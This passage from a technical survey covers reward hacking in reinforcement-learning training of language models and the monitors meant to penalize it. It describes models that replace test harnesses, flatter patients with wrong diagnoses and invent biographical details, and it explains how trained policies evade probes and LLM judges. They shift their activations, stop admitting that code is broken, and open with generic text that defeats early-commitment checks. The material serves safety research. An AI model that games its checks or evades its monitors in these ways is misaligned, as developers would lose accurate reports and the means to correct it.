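Their most successful method kept the policy close to the original model while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point. The weights on the rewards could become negative, so training pushed a reward back down if it overshot. This method outperformed a weighted sum with tuned fixed weights and was more stable when training ran three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10% too low limited the final quality, and setting them 10% too high brought overoptimization back.

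The method needs some access to the true goal, because finding a proxy point requires a measure of quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the idea to a single learned reward model. It located the proxy point by repeatedly training policies and scoring them with a more trusted model, then used the most cautious estimate. For a side check, the corresponding point is the flag rate below which further reductions no longer mean less hacking, and a developer needs a held-out test to find it.

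### Why a rarely triggered check has little influence

When there are several rewards, GRPO usually adds them up and normalizes the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show what this does to each component. Let R be the sum of rewards R₁ to R_K, with standard deviation σ, and let σ_i be the standard deviation of R_i. In a very large group, the advantage is

A = (R − mean of R) / σ

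Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number do not change a correlation, so the correlation of R_i with A equals its correlation with R:

Corr(R_i, A) = Cov(R_i, R) / (σ_i × σ)

The covariance of R_i with the total is its own variance plus its covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are independent, only σ_i² remains, and the variance of the total is the sum of the separate variances. Therefore

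Corr(R_i, A) = σ_i / √(σ₁² + … + σ_K²)

Suppose 35% of rollouts succeed and earn 1, and a side check independently subtracts 1 from 1% of rollouts. The task reward has a variance of 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, and the penalty has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, for a total of 0.2374. The penalty's correlation with the advantage is √0.0099 / √0.2374, or about 0.20, and the task reward's correlation with it is 0.98.

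| Task success | Rollouts penalized | Size of penalty | Penalty's correlation with the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1% | 1 | 0.20 |
| 35% | 0.1% | 1 | 0.07 |
| 98% | 1% | 1 | 0.58 |
| 35% | 1% | 5 | 0.72 |
| 35% | 1% | 10 | 0.90 |

As a check succeeds, it flags fewer rollouts, so its output varies less and it has less influence on training. Its influence grows when nearly every rollout completes the task, because the task reward then hardly varies. *SAW* (2026) reports a related pattern in tool-use training, where the correctness reward quickly leveled off while the formatting reward kept changing. The paper proposes reward weights that depend on the stage of training.

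The assumption of independence makes the check look more effective than it is in coding tasks, where hacks pass the tests. If all the penalized rollouts are successes, the penalty and the task reward partly cancel out, and the correlation falls from 0.20 to about 0.07. A penalty of 1 then lowers a flagged hack's reward only to that of a failed attempt.

These correlations describe all rollouts together, but real groups are small. With 16 rollouts per group and a 1% flag rate, about 85% of groups contain no flag, so the penalty has no effect on the update in those groups. In the other 15%, it can strongly affect the flagged rollout.

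### Giving each reward equal influence

Ichihara and colleagues found that policies exploit these differences in variance. They trained a Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, which varied more. Under ordinary GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and the model sometimes stopped writing in Japanese.

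Their alternative, MO-GRPO, normalizes each reward separately before adding them:

advantage = sum over i of (R_i − mean of R_i) / σ_i

With K uncorrelated rewards, each reward then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 for two rewards. An LLM judge preferred the resulting translations to the original model's in 68.8% of comparisons, while it preferred GRPO's in 35.6%.

Normalizing rewards separately also preserves distinctions that summing them first can erase. If one of two rollouts in a group earns nothing, GRPO gives the pair advantages of −1 and +1 whether the other earns one reward of 1 or two such rewards. *GDPO* (2026) identifies this loss of information and likewise normalizes each reward before combining them. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains caregiver agents in multi-turn conversations, treats the dominance of high-variance rewards as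 a known failure of GRPO.

Equal influence has a drawback when a check rarely flags anything. If one rollout in a group of 16 is flagged, separate normalization gives it −3.9 from the check, whether the original penalty was 0.01 or 100 and whether or not the flag was correct. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can be a poor choice when rewards differ in importance or reliability. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) adds that normalization is still an implicit form of weighting, so conflicting rewards can still interfere with each other.

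### Why a larger weight leaves the blind spots

Raising the penalty can fix a check that has too little influence. In another experiment, Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama with GRPO to translate into Chinese, which raised the share of outputs in other languages from 14.7% to 68.7%. A language detector recognized this hack reliably, and a large penalty for non-Chinese output reduced the share to 1.2%. The same detector applied the penalty and counted the violations, but a separate judge also preferred the penalized model to the original in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 33.2% for the model trained without the penalty.

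A larger penalty does nothing about hacks that the check misses. Take a group of 16 coding rollouts with one flagged hack, one unflagged hack, four honest successes and ten failures. Passing the tests earns 1, and GRPO normalizes the total reward. The advantages are:

| Size of penalty | Flagged hack | Unflagged hack | Honest success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.67 | 1.48 | 1.48 | −0.67 |
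| 10 | −3.80 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| 100 | −3.87 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

An unflagged hack always has the same advantage as an honest success, because both pass the tests and neither receives a flag. No formula that uses only these two rewards can distinguish them, including separate normalization. Once the penalty is large enough, increasing it hardly changes the flagged hack's advantage, which cannot fall below −3.87 in a group of 16. The increase mainly shrinks the difference in advantage between success and failure, so the policy learns less about the task.

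An adjustable weight also fails to account for hacks that the check misses. If the policy replaces flagged hacks with unflagged ones, the flag rate drops below the ceiling and the rule reduces λ, even if the total number of hacks has risen.

Agents that search for information show how a composite reward can miss the intended behavior entirely. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, describe a common reward for such agents:

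reward = λ × format score + (1 − λ) × answer score

An agent that makes valid search requests, ignores the results and answers correctly from memory earns the full reward for every value of λ. Ma and colleagues call this *tool-call hacking*. They also found that an agent trained with existing methods gradually relied on fewer of its search tools.

The remedy adds rewards that depend on the retrieved evidence. At each step, the agent must state whether the last search results helped and cite the documents it used. A program rewards the step if the statement and citations are consistent and the documents exist. An agent could pass this check by citing any document it had retrieved, so the method also changes the evidence and bases another reward on whether the agent's judgment of its usefulness changes accordingly. This test is harder to pass without reading the results, but it covers the agent's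 judgment of the evidence, not its final answer. A further reward compares the final answer with the retrieved evidence. As training proceeds, the method gradually shifts weight from the step-by-step checks to the correctness of the answer, which gives the agent less incentive to keep using its sources.

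## Monitors that penalize hacking in coding, medical chat and biography tasks

Monitors judge directly whether a rollout is a hack, whereas consistency tests and reward ensembles look for signs that tend to accompany hacking. In 670 training runs on three tasks, Wong and colleagues studied how well penalizing monitor-flagged rollouts works and why it often fails.

### Three tasks with known loopholes

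All the runs trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, using GRPO with 16 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. The model answered without written reasoning, so the monitors' only inputs were its answers or its activations. Runs lasted 400 steps, or 200 for the biography task. The researchers repeated each setting with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems.

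In the coding task, the policy solves problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. Code earns a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests. The loophole is that the policy's code can replace the function that runs the tests. A rollout counts as a hack if it passes its own replacement but fails the real tests. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, ran an earlier version of this task with three seeds. The model attempted the hack in 0.09% of rollouts before training and hacked 79% of the time after 200 steps without a monitor.

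In the medical task, the policy answers patients' messages, each ending with a leading question that suggests a wrong diagnosis half the time. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it is consistent with a physician's reference answer, and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient. The hack is sycophancy, which here means agreeing with the patient's wrong suggestion. The policy learned to do this more often even though a correct answer gets twice the reward.

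In the biography task, the policy writes a paragraph about a famous person. The reward combines detail (the number of checkable claims, up to 15), correctness (the share of claims that a Wikipedia excerpt supports) and writing quality. The loophole is that detail gets double weight. Without a monitor, the policy filled its biographies with invented specifics. Its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11. Training with equal weights raised correctness to 0.49.

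A developer who looked only at the total score could easily miss this hack. The hacking policy scored 1.46, with all three scores weighted equally and a small deduction for overly simple prose. The scores of the policy trained without the loophole add up to 1.40 before any deduction.

Each task had two kinds of monitor, probes and a judge model. The probes were trained on datasets about a related behavior. The coding probe was trained mostly on examples of deceptive answers, so it was a kind of lie detector. The usual judge was Qwen3 235B, a much larger model, whose prompt described the task and reward hacking in general but did not mention the loophole. In the standard coding setup, a flag subtracted 3 points, as many as the model earned for passing the tests.

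The researchers compared training runs that used these monitors with runs on a version of the task without the loophole, runs with the loophole and no monitor, and runs with monitors that used the true labels. They also simulated less accurate monitors by flipping true labels at random. They counted a coding run as hacked if hacks eventually outnumbered correct answers or if the rate of correct answers fell below half its starting value.

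With the standard probe or judge, most coding runs still ended in hacking. On problems without the loophole, the judge-monitored policies performed slightly better than the starting model, and the probe-monitored ones slightly worse. Both performed much worse than the policies trained without a loophole.

### What the penalty has to outweigh

Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Wong and colleagues compare the expected rewards for hacking and for trying to solve the problem under a simulated monitor that is right 90% of the time. A hack earns 3.5 and loses 3 if the monitor flags it, so on average it earns

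3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

At the point where hacking usually takes off, the policy solves about 35% of problems. An honest attempt then earns about 1.25, which matches the calculation

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

where the last term is the cost of false alarms. Honest attempts earn more, so training should favor them on average.

The same calculation works for any monitor. Let r be its recall, f its false positive rate, s the share of honest attempts that succeed, and w the penalty as a multiple of the reward for passing the tests. Honest attempts earn more than hacks on average if

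w × (r − f) > 1 − s

If the success rate is 35% and the penalty equals the reward for passing, recall must exceed the false positive rate by more than 65 percentage points. The table applies this threshold to the error rates the researchers measured before monitored training. They also tried GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.5 as judges.

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Expected reward for a hack | Expected reward for an honest attempt |
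|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 1.55 |
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Standard probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 67.3% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| GLM 5.1 judge | 67.0% | 4.2% | 1.49 | 1.42 |
| Kimi K2.5 judge | 87.1% | 4.7% | 0.89 | 1.41 |

Even with the standard probe's penalty, hacking earned more reward than honest work from the start, so a policy had no need to learn to evade the probe. With the Qwen judge, the two earned about the same, and a small drop in the judge's recall would have been enough to favor hacking. On these data, the probe was 76% accurate and the judge was 86% accurate, although the paper's abstract describes models that evade "highly accurate monitors".

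The averages also leave out differences between problems. GRPO compares rollouts for the same problem, and s is 0 on a problem that the policy never solves. If the penalty equals the reward for passing, hacking such a problem still earns more on average than failing it, unless the monitor is perfect. *Steering RL Training* describes a run that failed in this way. The monitor was 90% accurate, but hacks still earned 0.8 on average, while most failed attempts earned 0.5. A penalty of 4 instead of 3 would have lowered the average reward for a hack to −0.1.

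### Random errors and systematic errors

Accuracy before training did not predict which monitors would work. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors of the same or higher accuracy at suppressing hacking and preserving coding performance. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the pattern of errors. Simulated monitors miss hacks at random, but a real monitor that misses one hack will probably miss similar ones, and training makes those hacks more common.

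Expected rewards alone cannot explain the result for the 70% monitor, under which hacking earned more than twice as much as honest work. But a simulated monitor keeps the same error rates throughout training, while the Qwen judge's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points in the three runs where the researchers examined it most closely.

Other work supports the distinction between random and systematic errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty answer checker. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed final accuracy. When the checker systematically accepted some wrong answers, accuracy leveled off early or collapsed, depending on which ones it accepted.

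The initial error rate did not predict the outcome. In one experiment, the checker accepted any answer close enough to the true one, and the researchers then halved the accepted range by allowing errors on only one side. This lowered the initial error rate but made the trained models worse, probably because it pushed their answers consistently too high or too low. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) likewise found that training amplified mistakes that a verifier accepted on many prompts and tended to suppress isolated ones. This fits the role of error coherence in majority-vote training.

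### Two stages of evading a probe

*Representation drift* is a probe's score on the trained policy's activations minus its score on the original model's. When drift is negative, a response gets a less suspicious score than it would have before training.

In every run with a probe penalty, hacking first spread through responses that the probe would have missed even on the original model's activations. The trained policy's activations shifted only after hacking had become common, which led the probe to give the same text lower scores. With the standard probe, these scores fell by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

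The measurements during training show that the probe's existing blind spots were enough to let the hacking spread. Someone investigating a failed run by testing only the final model would find both the hacking and the shift in activations, and might conclude that the shift had allowed the hacking to spread, because the test would not show which came first.

The probe affected training only by lowering the reward for flagged rollouts, and this was enough to shift the policy's activations over a few hundred steps. Training did not calculate how each activation affected the probe's score, as it would have if the experimenters had made the score part of a differentiable loss.

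The shift occurred mostly near the layer that the penalized probe read, layer 22 of the model's 36. Probes trained on the same data showed some drift at layer 18, none at layer 9 and a slight shift in the opposite direction at layers 27 and 35. A second probe that never affects the reward might therefore stay informative for longer if it reads a distant layer. This would help only against shifts in activations, since hacks that exploit gaps in the training data could escape both probes.

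Researchers disagree about whether anyone should train models against probes. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, reports that many AI safety researchers consider this "the most forbidden technique". Nanda does not claim that using it in frontier models would be beneficial overall, but argues that it could be very helpful and that finding out requires research. One concern is that a policy that learns to evade one probe may also become harder to study with other tools.

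### Evasion that carries over to other judges

When the monitor was an LLM judge, the changes appeared in the text of the policy's responses. The researchers used another language model to list features of these responses, then measured how common each feature was and whether the judge was less accurate when it was present. The judge missed hacks more often when they came with explanations and superficial signs of testing, and these features became several times as common under the judge's penalty.

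Individually, these features correlated very weakly with the judge's mistakes (around −0.03), and some that became more common made hacks easier to catch. A clearer change was a drop in admissions that the code was broken or incomplete. The judge was most likely to catch hacks whose text included such an admission. These admissions appeared in 42% of hacks without a monitor and 6% under the judge.

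The policy's new behaviors also misled judges that were not used in its training. The table shows how much accuracy fell in the first three runs trained against Qwen3 235B.

| Judge | Used in training | Fall in accuracy, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Yes | 43 | not reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 34 | 19 to 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | No | 33 | 14 to 51 |
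| GLM 5.1 | No | 30 | 12 to 48 |

With only three runs, the intervals are wide, but all three exclude zero. A developer who audits one judge with a second judge kept out of training would therefore get less protection than one might expect, because models from different developers can share blind spots, as they can in reward model ensembles. All four judges used the same prompt, which may have made their mistakes more similar. Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might reduce the problem.

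Stronger judges did help when used in training. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B had almost identical recall and false positive rates beforehand, but the policies trained with GLM solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen. GLM's accuracy also fell less during training, and hacking occurred in fewer runs. This is the study's clearest example of two monitors that performed equally well on fixed data but differently under training pressure. The study compares only a few judges, however, and the researchers say the pattern needs more testing.

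Letting the judge reason before giving a score made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training but GLM 5.1 less accurate. With reasoning, GLM seemed more easily misled by comments that justified the hack.

### How strongly the monitor should affect the reward

A weak penalty leaves hacking profitable, but a strong one can make avoiding flags the policy's main source of reward. Wong and colleagues measure this balance with *monitor reward dominance*:

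dominance = average size of the penalty / (average reward for compiling + average reward for passing)

They calculate dominance over the first 20 steps, before hacking appears. Suppose all the code compiles, 20% of rollouts pass the tests, and the monitor flags 10% of all rollouts, with a penalty of 3 for each. The average penalty is 0.3, and the rest of the reward averages 1.1 (0.5 for compiling and 0.6 for passing tests). Dividing 0.3 by 1.1 gives a dominance of about 0.27.

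They varied dominance by changing the penalty's size and form and the threshold for flagging a rollout. Besides a fixed penalty for flagged rollouts, they tried a progressive penalty proportional to the monitor's score, and *screening*, which drops flagged rollouts from training without penalizing them.

Higher dominance was associated with less hacking (correlation −0.65) and more representation drift (correlation −0.24, negative because more evasion means a more negative drift). The link with hacking was much stronger. Based on the squared correlations, dominance accounts for about 42% of the variation in hacking and 6% of the variation in drift.

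Penalties worth half the reward for passing did not reduce hacking, and the policy did not need to evade the monitor. The inequality above predicts this. With w = 0.5 and a success rate of 35%, recall would have to exceed the false positive rate by more than 130 percentage points, but even a perfect monitor can only reach a difference of 100.

Hacks are extremely rare in the first 20 steps of the coding task, so almost all the penalties in that period fall on honest rollouts. The way dominance is defined limits its usefulness, because a perfect monitor would score close to zero and could still suppress hacking. Among imperfect monitors, high dominance mostly means large or frequent false alarms, which create an incentive for even an honest policy to change how it appears to the monitor.

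In one run, the researchers lowered the probe's threshold so far that it flagged about 60% of rollouts at the start, all of them honest. Hacking never appeared, but the policy's activations gradually shifted, with an average drift of −0.2, until the probe flagged almost nothing. On a fixed set of known hacks, the probe's recall was 89% with the original model's activations and 48% with the trained policy's. The held-out measure of hacking looked perfect throughout, even though the probe had become much less able to detect a hack that might appear later.

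Egashira and colleagues saw a similar response to false alarms in their arithmetic task. When their checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and another learned to confuse the program that identified the language. Both models kept improving at arithmetic.

At the highest penalty settings, some runs *degenerated*, meaning that the policy settled on useless answers instead of trying to solve the problems. These answers earned almost nothing but avoided the penalties that other failed attempts received. Degeneration occurred in 40% of runs with a progressive penalty at twice the reward for passing, but in only 12 of all 670 runs, two of them in a separate experiment that gave partial credit for passing some of the tests. Drift averaged −0.62 in the runs that degenerated under a probe, more than twice the level under the standard probe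 penalty.

### Dropping flagged rollouts

Screening completely removed representation drift when the monitor was a probe, which may be because of how GRPO calculates advantages. With a penalty, two equally wrong answers can receive different rewards because the probe flagged only one of them, so the update favors whatever helped the other avoid the flag. Screening removes the flagged answer from the comparison, and the remaining answers differ only in their task reward.

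Screening still allowed hacking because a hack that the probe missed kept its full reward. Screening gave no benefit with LLM judges. Even when the monitor used the true labels, the model still hacked in 4 of the 10 coding runs, although the program removed every successful hack from the updates.

The cause was similar behavior that did not meet the definition of a hack. Some rollouts replaced the tests but also solved the problem, and others tried to replace the tests and failed. Screening left both in the batch. Correct solutions that also replaced the tests earned the full reward, so the policy learned to replace the tests more often. Screening never penalizes a successful hack, so no penalty discouraged this behavior.

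*Steering RL Training* had reported better results for screening with true labels. Hacking was only 0.9% after 200 steps with three seeds, though it was slowly rising. The later study used more seeds and ran for twice as long, so there were more chances for hacking to rise sharply.

Even so, the earlier study found that penalties worked better than screening across monitors of different accuracy. Hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. In one screening run, an inaccurate probe removed more than half of the batch, so the few hacks it missed had a large influence on each update.

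The two studies appear to disagree largely because they measured different things. A penalty discourages hacking more strongly, while screening damages the probe less. A developer who wants to keep using a probe after training has a reason to prefer screening, if the probe flags both hacks and the behavior leading up to them.

### Probes trained on the same task

*Steering RL Training* also reported better results for probe penalties than the later study did, because its probe was trained on examples of the same hack. The model hacked in none of the three runs with the probe, although the probe was only 80% accurate during training. With a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, the model hacked in one of three runs.

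Wong and colleagues tested this idea again with more seeds. They trained a probe on outputs from three unmonitored runs that had learned to hack. The probe had 92% recall and 94% accuracy on new outputs from the same task. They then used the probe as a penalty in ten new runs, three with the same seeds as before and seven with different seeds.

The probe suppressed hacking in both groups. There was no drift with the original seeds, but the average drift with new seeds was −0.32, at least as large as with the standard probe. So the policy had learned to lower the probe's scores even though it wasn't hacking.

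The method is less attractive than its hacking rates suggest. The only runs without drift used the same data order as the runs that had produced the probe's examples. To avoid drift this way, a developer would have to let a model learn the hack, train a probe on the results and then repeat the whole run, which the researchers consider too expensive for most large training runs. Three seeds are also too few to rule out other explanations for the difference.

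### Easier problems

The researchers also reduced hacking by training on easier problems, without changing the monitor. They built three coding datasets of equal size, on which the starting model's success rates were 20%, 38% and 49%. Without a monitor, the model hacked in all runs on the hardest set and 60% of runs on the easiest. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set, and final performance was about 4 percentage points higher. The same pattern appeared in runs with monitors.

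Easier problems reduce the advantage of a hack. In a group of 16 rollouts where the other 15 fail, a single hack has a GRPO advantage of about 3.9. If 8 of the others solve the problem honestly, the hack's advantage is only about 0.9, the same as that of each honest solution. Easier problems also reduce the gap a monitor needs between its recall and false positive rate. By the inequality, if the penalty equals the reward for passing, raising the success rate from 20% to 49% reduces the required gap from 80 to 51 percentage points.

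To test whether easier problems had only delayed the hacking, the researchers extended the runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps. Hacking rates hardly changed. Giving partial credit for each test passed, which also makes rewards more common, had no clear effect.

The order of the problems matters too. Wong and colleagues recommend easier problems or *curriculum learning*, which usually means starting with easy problems and moving to harder ones. But *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that ordering problems from easy to hard made hacking worse. One possible reason is that this order groups the hardest problems at the end, where honest successes are rare and a hack gains the largest advantage. The experiments on difficulty changed which problems the policy saw, not their order, so they support mixing in easier problems more than a curriculum.

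Deng and colleagues studied 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The runs covered two coding loopholes, one of which was replacing the tests. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks. Onset came earlier with more rollouts per prompt, but not necessarily in models that hacked more before training.

Onset also varied between repeated runs of the same setup. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the median onset in five others with identical settings, they were off by about 24% on average. Wong and colleagues ran ten seeds per setting, which is therefore a strength of their study, though small differences between settings could still be due to chance.

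### Applying the lessons to medical chat and biographies

The researchers used the coding results to redesign the monitors for the other two tasks. They lowered the thresholds to raise recall and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also switched to a stronger judge and, for the probes, used screening instead of a penalty. The table compares the results with unmonitored training.

| Task and monitor | Standard design | Improved design: change in hacking rate |
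|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

In medical chat, both improved designs reduced sycophancy to about the level of a policy trained without the loophole. The probe lowered performance by 1.2 percentage points, while the judge caused no measurable drop.

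The medical probe also shows that accuracy is a poor guide to usefulness. At the standard threshold, it caught 18% of known hacks and flagged 10% of honest answers. At the lower threshold, it caught 75% and flagged 48%. Its accuracy barely changed, from 62% to 61%, but the redesigned intervention worked and the standard one did not. Flagging almost half of the honest answers would do a lot of harm under a penalty, but under screening it mainly reduces the amount of training data.

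The biography judge eliminated the hack as the researchers defined it. Removing one change at a time showed that the lower threshold and the stronger judge were both essential. The policy's correctness score rose from 0.23 before training to 0.32, well below the 0.49 it reached without the loophole, so preventing the extreme cases only partly restored what the policy would otherwise have learned.

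The biography probe remained weak. Its recall was 68% on labeled data but about 30% on the hacks that appeared as hacking rose sharply in training. Correctness with the improved probe was 0.11, the same as with no monitor. Easier problems and screening, which had helped elsewhere, slightly worsened the result. Screening has little effect when the probe misses about 70% of the hacks, because those hacks keep their full reward.

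Wong and colleagues claimed in a conference abstract for an earlier version of their paper that the improved designs cut hacking from 70–100% to 0%. In the November 2026 version, they claim a return to pre-training levels for only some of those designs, and they conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without some effect on performance.

All these results come from one small model that answered without written reasoning. A larger model might find subtler ways past a monitor, and its activations might be harder to probe. The loopholes were also known in advance, and a program or another model could label the hacks. For the improved designs, the researchers used labeled examples of each hack to choose the thresholds for the medical and biography probes. A developer facing an unknown loophole would have no such examples, although the researchers suggest setting the threshold from the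 rate of false alarms in the first 15 to 20 steps.

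## Penalizing early commitment to an answer

A policy that takes a shortcut can often give its final answer after writing very little of its reasoning. Suppose a program interrupts the reasoning after a tenth of the text and makes the policy answer. A policy that works through the problem will usually answer wrongly, while one that copies a leaked answer can already give that answer. A side check based on this difference can work even when all of the reasoning looks honest.

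### Auditing with forced early answers

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built an auditing tool called TRACE on this idea. TRACE cuts the reasoning at several points, makes the policy answer from each partial text, and records the average proxy reward of the answers at each cut. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of the reasoning kept. The score is 1 if the forced answers earn the full reward at every cut, and about 0.2 if they earn it only once 80% of the reasoning is in place. TRACE flags responses that score above the policy's average score before training.

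The researchers trained small open models on math and coding problems with planted loopholes. In one version of the math task, the prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. To label hacks, they replaced that answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed. They measured detection by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On math, TRACE came close to an F1 of 1.0 for a 3-billion-parameter model, while a 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the reasoning leveled off at about 0.7. On code, TRACE reached about 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter monitor stayed below 0.1.

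TRACE did less well early in training. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared TRACE with its own method and again measured an F1 of about 0.6 for TRACE on code. On math, TRACE's F1 reached at most 0.53 before hacking became dominant. The original math test began only once the hacking model earned more reward than an honest one, when hacks were already common.

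TRACE needs a verifier to score the forced answers. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the need for a verifier by comparing each forced answer with the model's own final answer. *Self-commitment latency* is the share of its reasoning a model needs before at least four of five forced answers match its final one. They gave a small Qwen model 50 school math problems, each with and without the answer as a hint. The median latency was 73% without the hint and 3% with it, and latency separated the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.878. Other measures computed from the same data reached AUROCs of up to 0.926.

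Much of this separation comes from the setup. The hint stayed in the prompt when the program forced an early answer, so the model could copy it. Nobody had trained the model to hack. Shen and colleagues treat early commitment as a reason to inspect a response, not as proof of hacking.

The two tools can disagree. In another of TRACE's math tasks, the verifier accepted any negative number, and the trained model gave negative answers at every cut. If those numbers differ from cut to cut, the TRACE score is high because they all earn the reward, but the model appears to commit late because few of them match its final answer. Conversely, a model that isn't reward hacking but commits early to a wrong answer has a low TRACE score.

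### Honest models also settle early

Early commitment is common in ordinary reasoning. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five reasoning models produced 41–52% of their reasoning after first reaching their final answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models often switch to a stable answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends.

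How early a model commits to an answer depends on the model and the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read the final answers of two large models from their activations almost immediately on easy factual questions, but only gradually on hard science questions. Within one model family, larger models' answers to the easy questions were generally readable earlier.

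Recent models need less written reasoning than their predecessors did, so a threshold that separates hacks from honest work in a small model may flag honest work in a stronger one. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved ones that take about 6 minutes.

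### Turning the audit into a penalty

Wang, Joshi and colleagues expected that penalizing high TRACE scores would teach a policy to hack with low scores, but they did not test this. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) tested the idea with a penalty based on self-commitment.

The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was trained to solve short Python problems. It was shown one test for each problem and rewarded for passing it. Two held-out tests per problem never affected training. The main hack was to write code that fits the visible test without solving the problem. A rollout counted as a hack if it passed the visible test and failed at least one held-out test.

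For each rollout, the program cut the reasoning at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of its length. At each cut, the current policy wrote four forced answers. If c_j is the share of answers at cut j that match the final code, the score is

ψ = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + w₄c₄ + w₅c₅

The weights come from the trapezoid rule for the area under a curve. They add up to 1, and the middle cut has the largest weight (about 0.31, compared with 0.09 for the first and last). A policy that gives its final code at every cut has a ψ of 1. If none of four answers matches the final code at the first two cuts, one matches at the third, three at the fourth and all four at the last, ψ is 0.36.

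The penalty depends on how a rollout's score compares with the others for the same problem:

z = (ψ − mean of ψ in the group) / (standard deviation of ψ in the group)

training reward = task reward − α × max(z, 0)

Zhou and Tao set α to 1 and treated z as zero when all the scores in a group were equal. They also tried a linear probe and a lower-compute monitor that uses only the cut at 25%. They did three training runs with each monitor, each lasting 120 steps and using GRPO with eight rollouts per problem and a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001).

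They tested the monitors on 256 rollouts from late in an unmonitored run before training against them. Half the rollouts were hacks and half had passed the held-out tests. Three monitors were only moderately accurate, with an AUROC of 0.775 for the probe, 0.751 for the full curve and 0.732 for the single cut. An LLM judge scored 0.505, no better than guessing, so they left it out of the training runs. The probe had an advantage because they had fitted it to rollouts from the same set, though they always scored it on problems left out of the fitting.

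### The same score for opposite behaviors

At the end of training, Zhou and Tao collected 128 rollouts from each run and recomputed the score that the run had penalized. The median score was zero in all six runs that penalized early commitment.

| Monitor and seed | Median score | Hacks | Passed all tests | Failed the visible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full curve, seed 0 | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
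| Full curve, seed 1 | 0 | 93.8% | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| Full curve, seed 2 | 0 | 88.3% | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| Single cut, seed 0 | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| Single cut, seed 1 | 0 | 13.3% | 30.5% | 56.2% |
| Single cut, seed 2 | 0 | 9.4% | 34.4% | 56.2% |

The hacking share ranged from 9.4% to 93.8%. Runs with the same monitor used the same settings and the same problems in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the newly added weights and the randomness in sampling.

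The mean score was no more useful than the median. With the full curve, it was between 0.014 and 0.019 in all three runs. With the single cut, the run full of hacks had the lowest mean, 0.020, compared with 0.127 and 0.154 in the other two.

The penalty changed how the policies began their reasoning. An unmonitored run, in which 98.4% of rollouts were hacks, had a median ψ of 1, so its policy typically had its final code ready at every cut. In the three penalized runs dominated by hacks, the policy opened its reasoning with generic text, such as a general plan, and nearly every rollout in a run used the same kind of opening. A forced answer after such text did not match the final code, but the full response still ended in a hack. Almost all the hacks in two of these runs were of the usual kind, but in the third, 86 of 113 were of some other kind that Zhou and Tao have not identified.

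An honest run can also reach zero, because two programs match only if their text is identical apart from spacing. A hack in this task is usually a very short program, but an honest solution is longer and the policy can write it in many ways. An early forced answer may already be correct and still count as a mismatch. So a zero can mean a delayed hack, an honest solution that the policy worked out late, or one that it found early but later wrote differently.

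### Why a zero score is cheap

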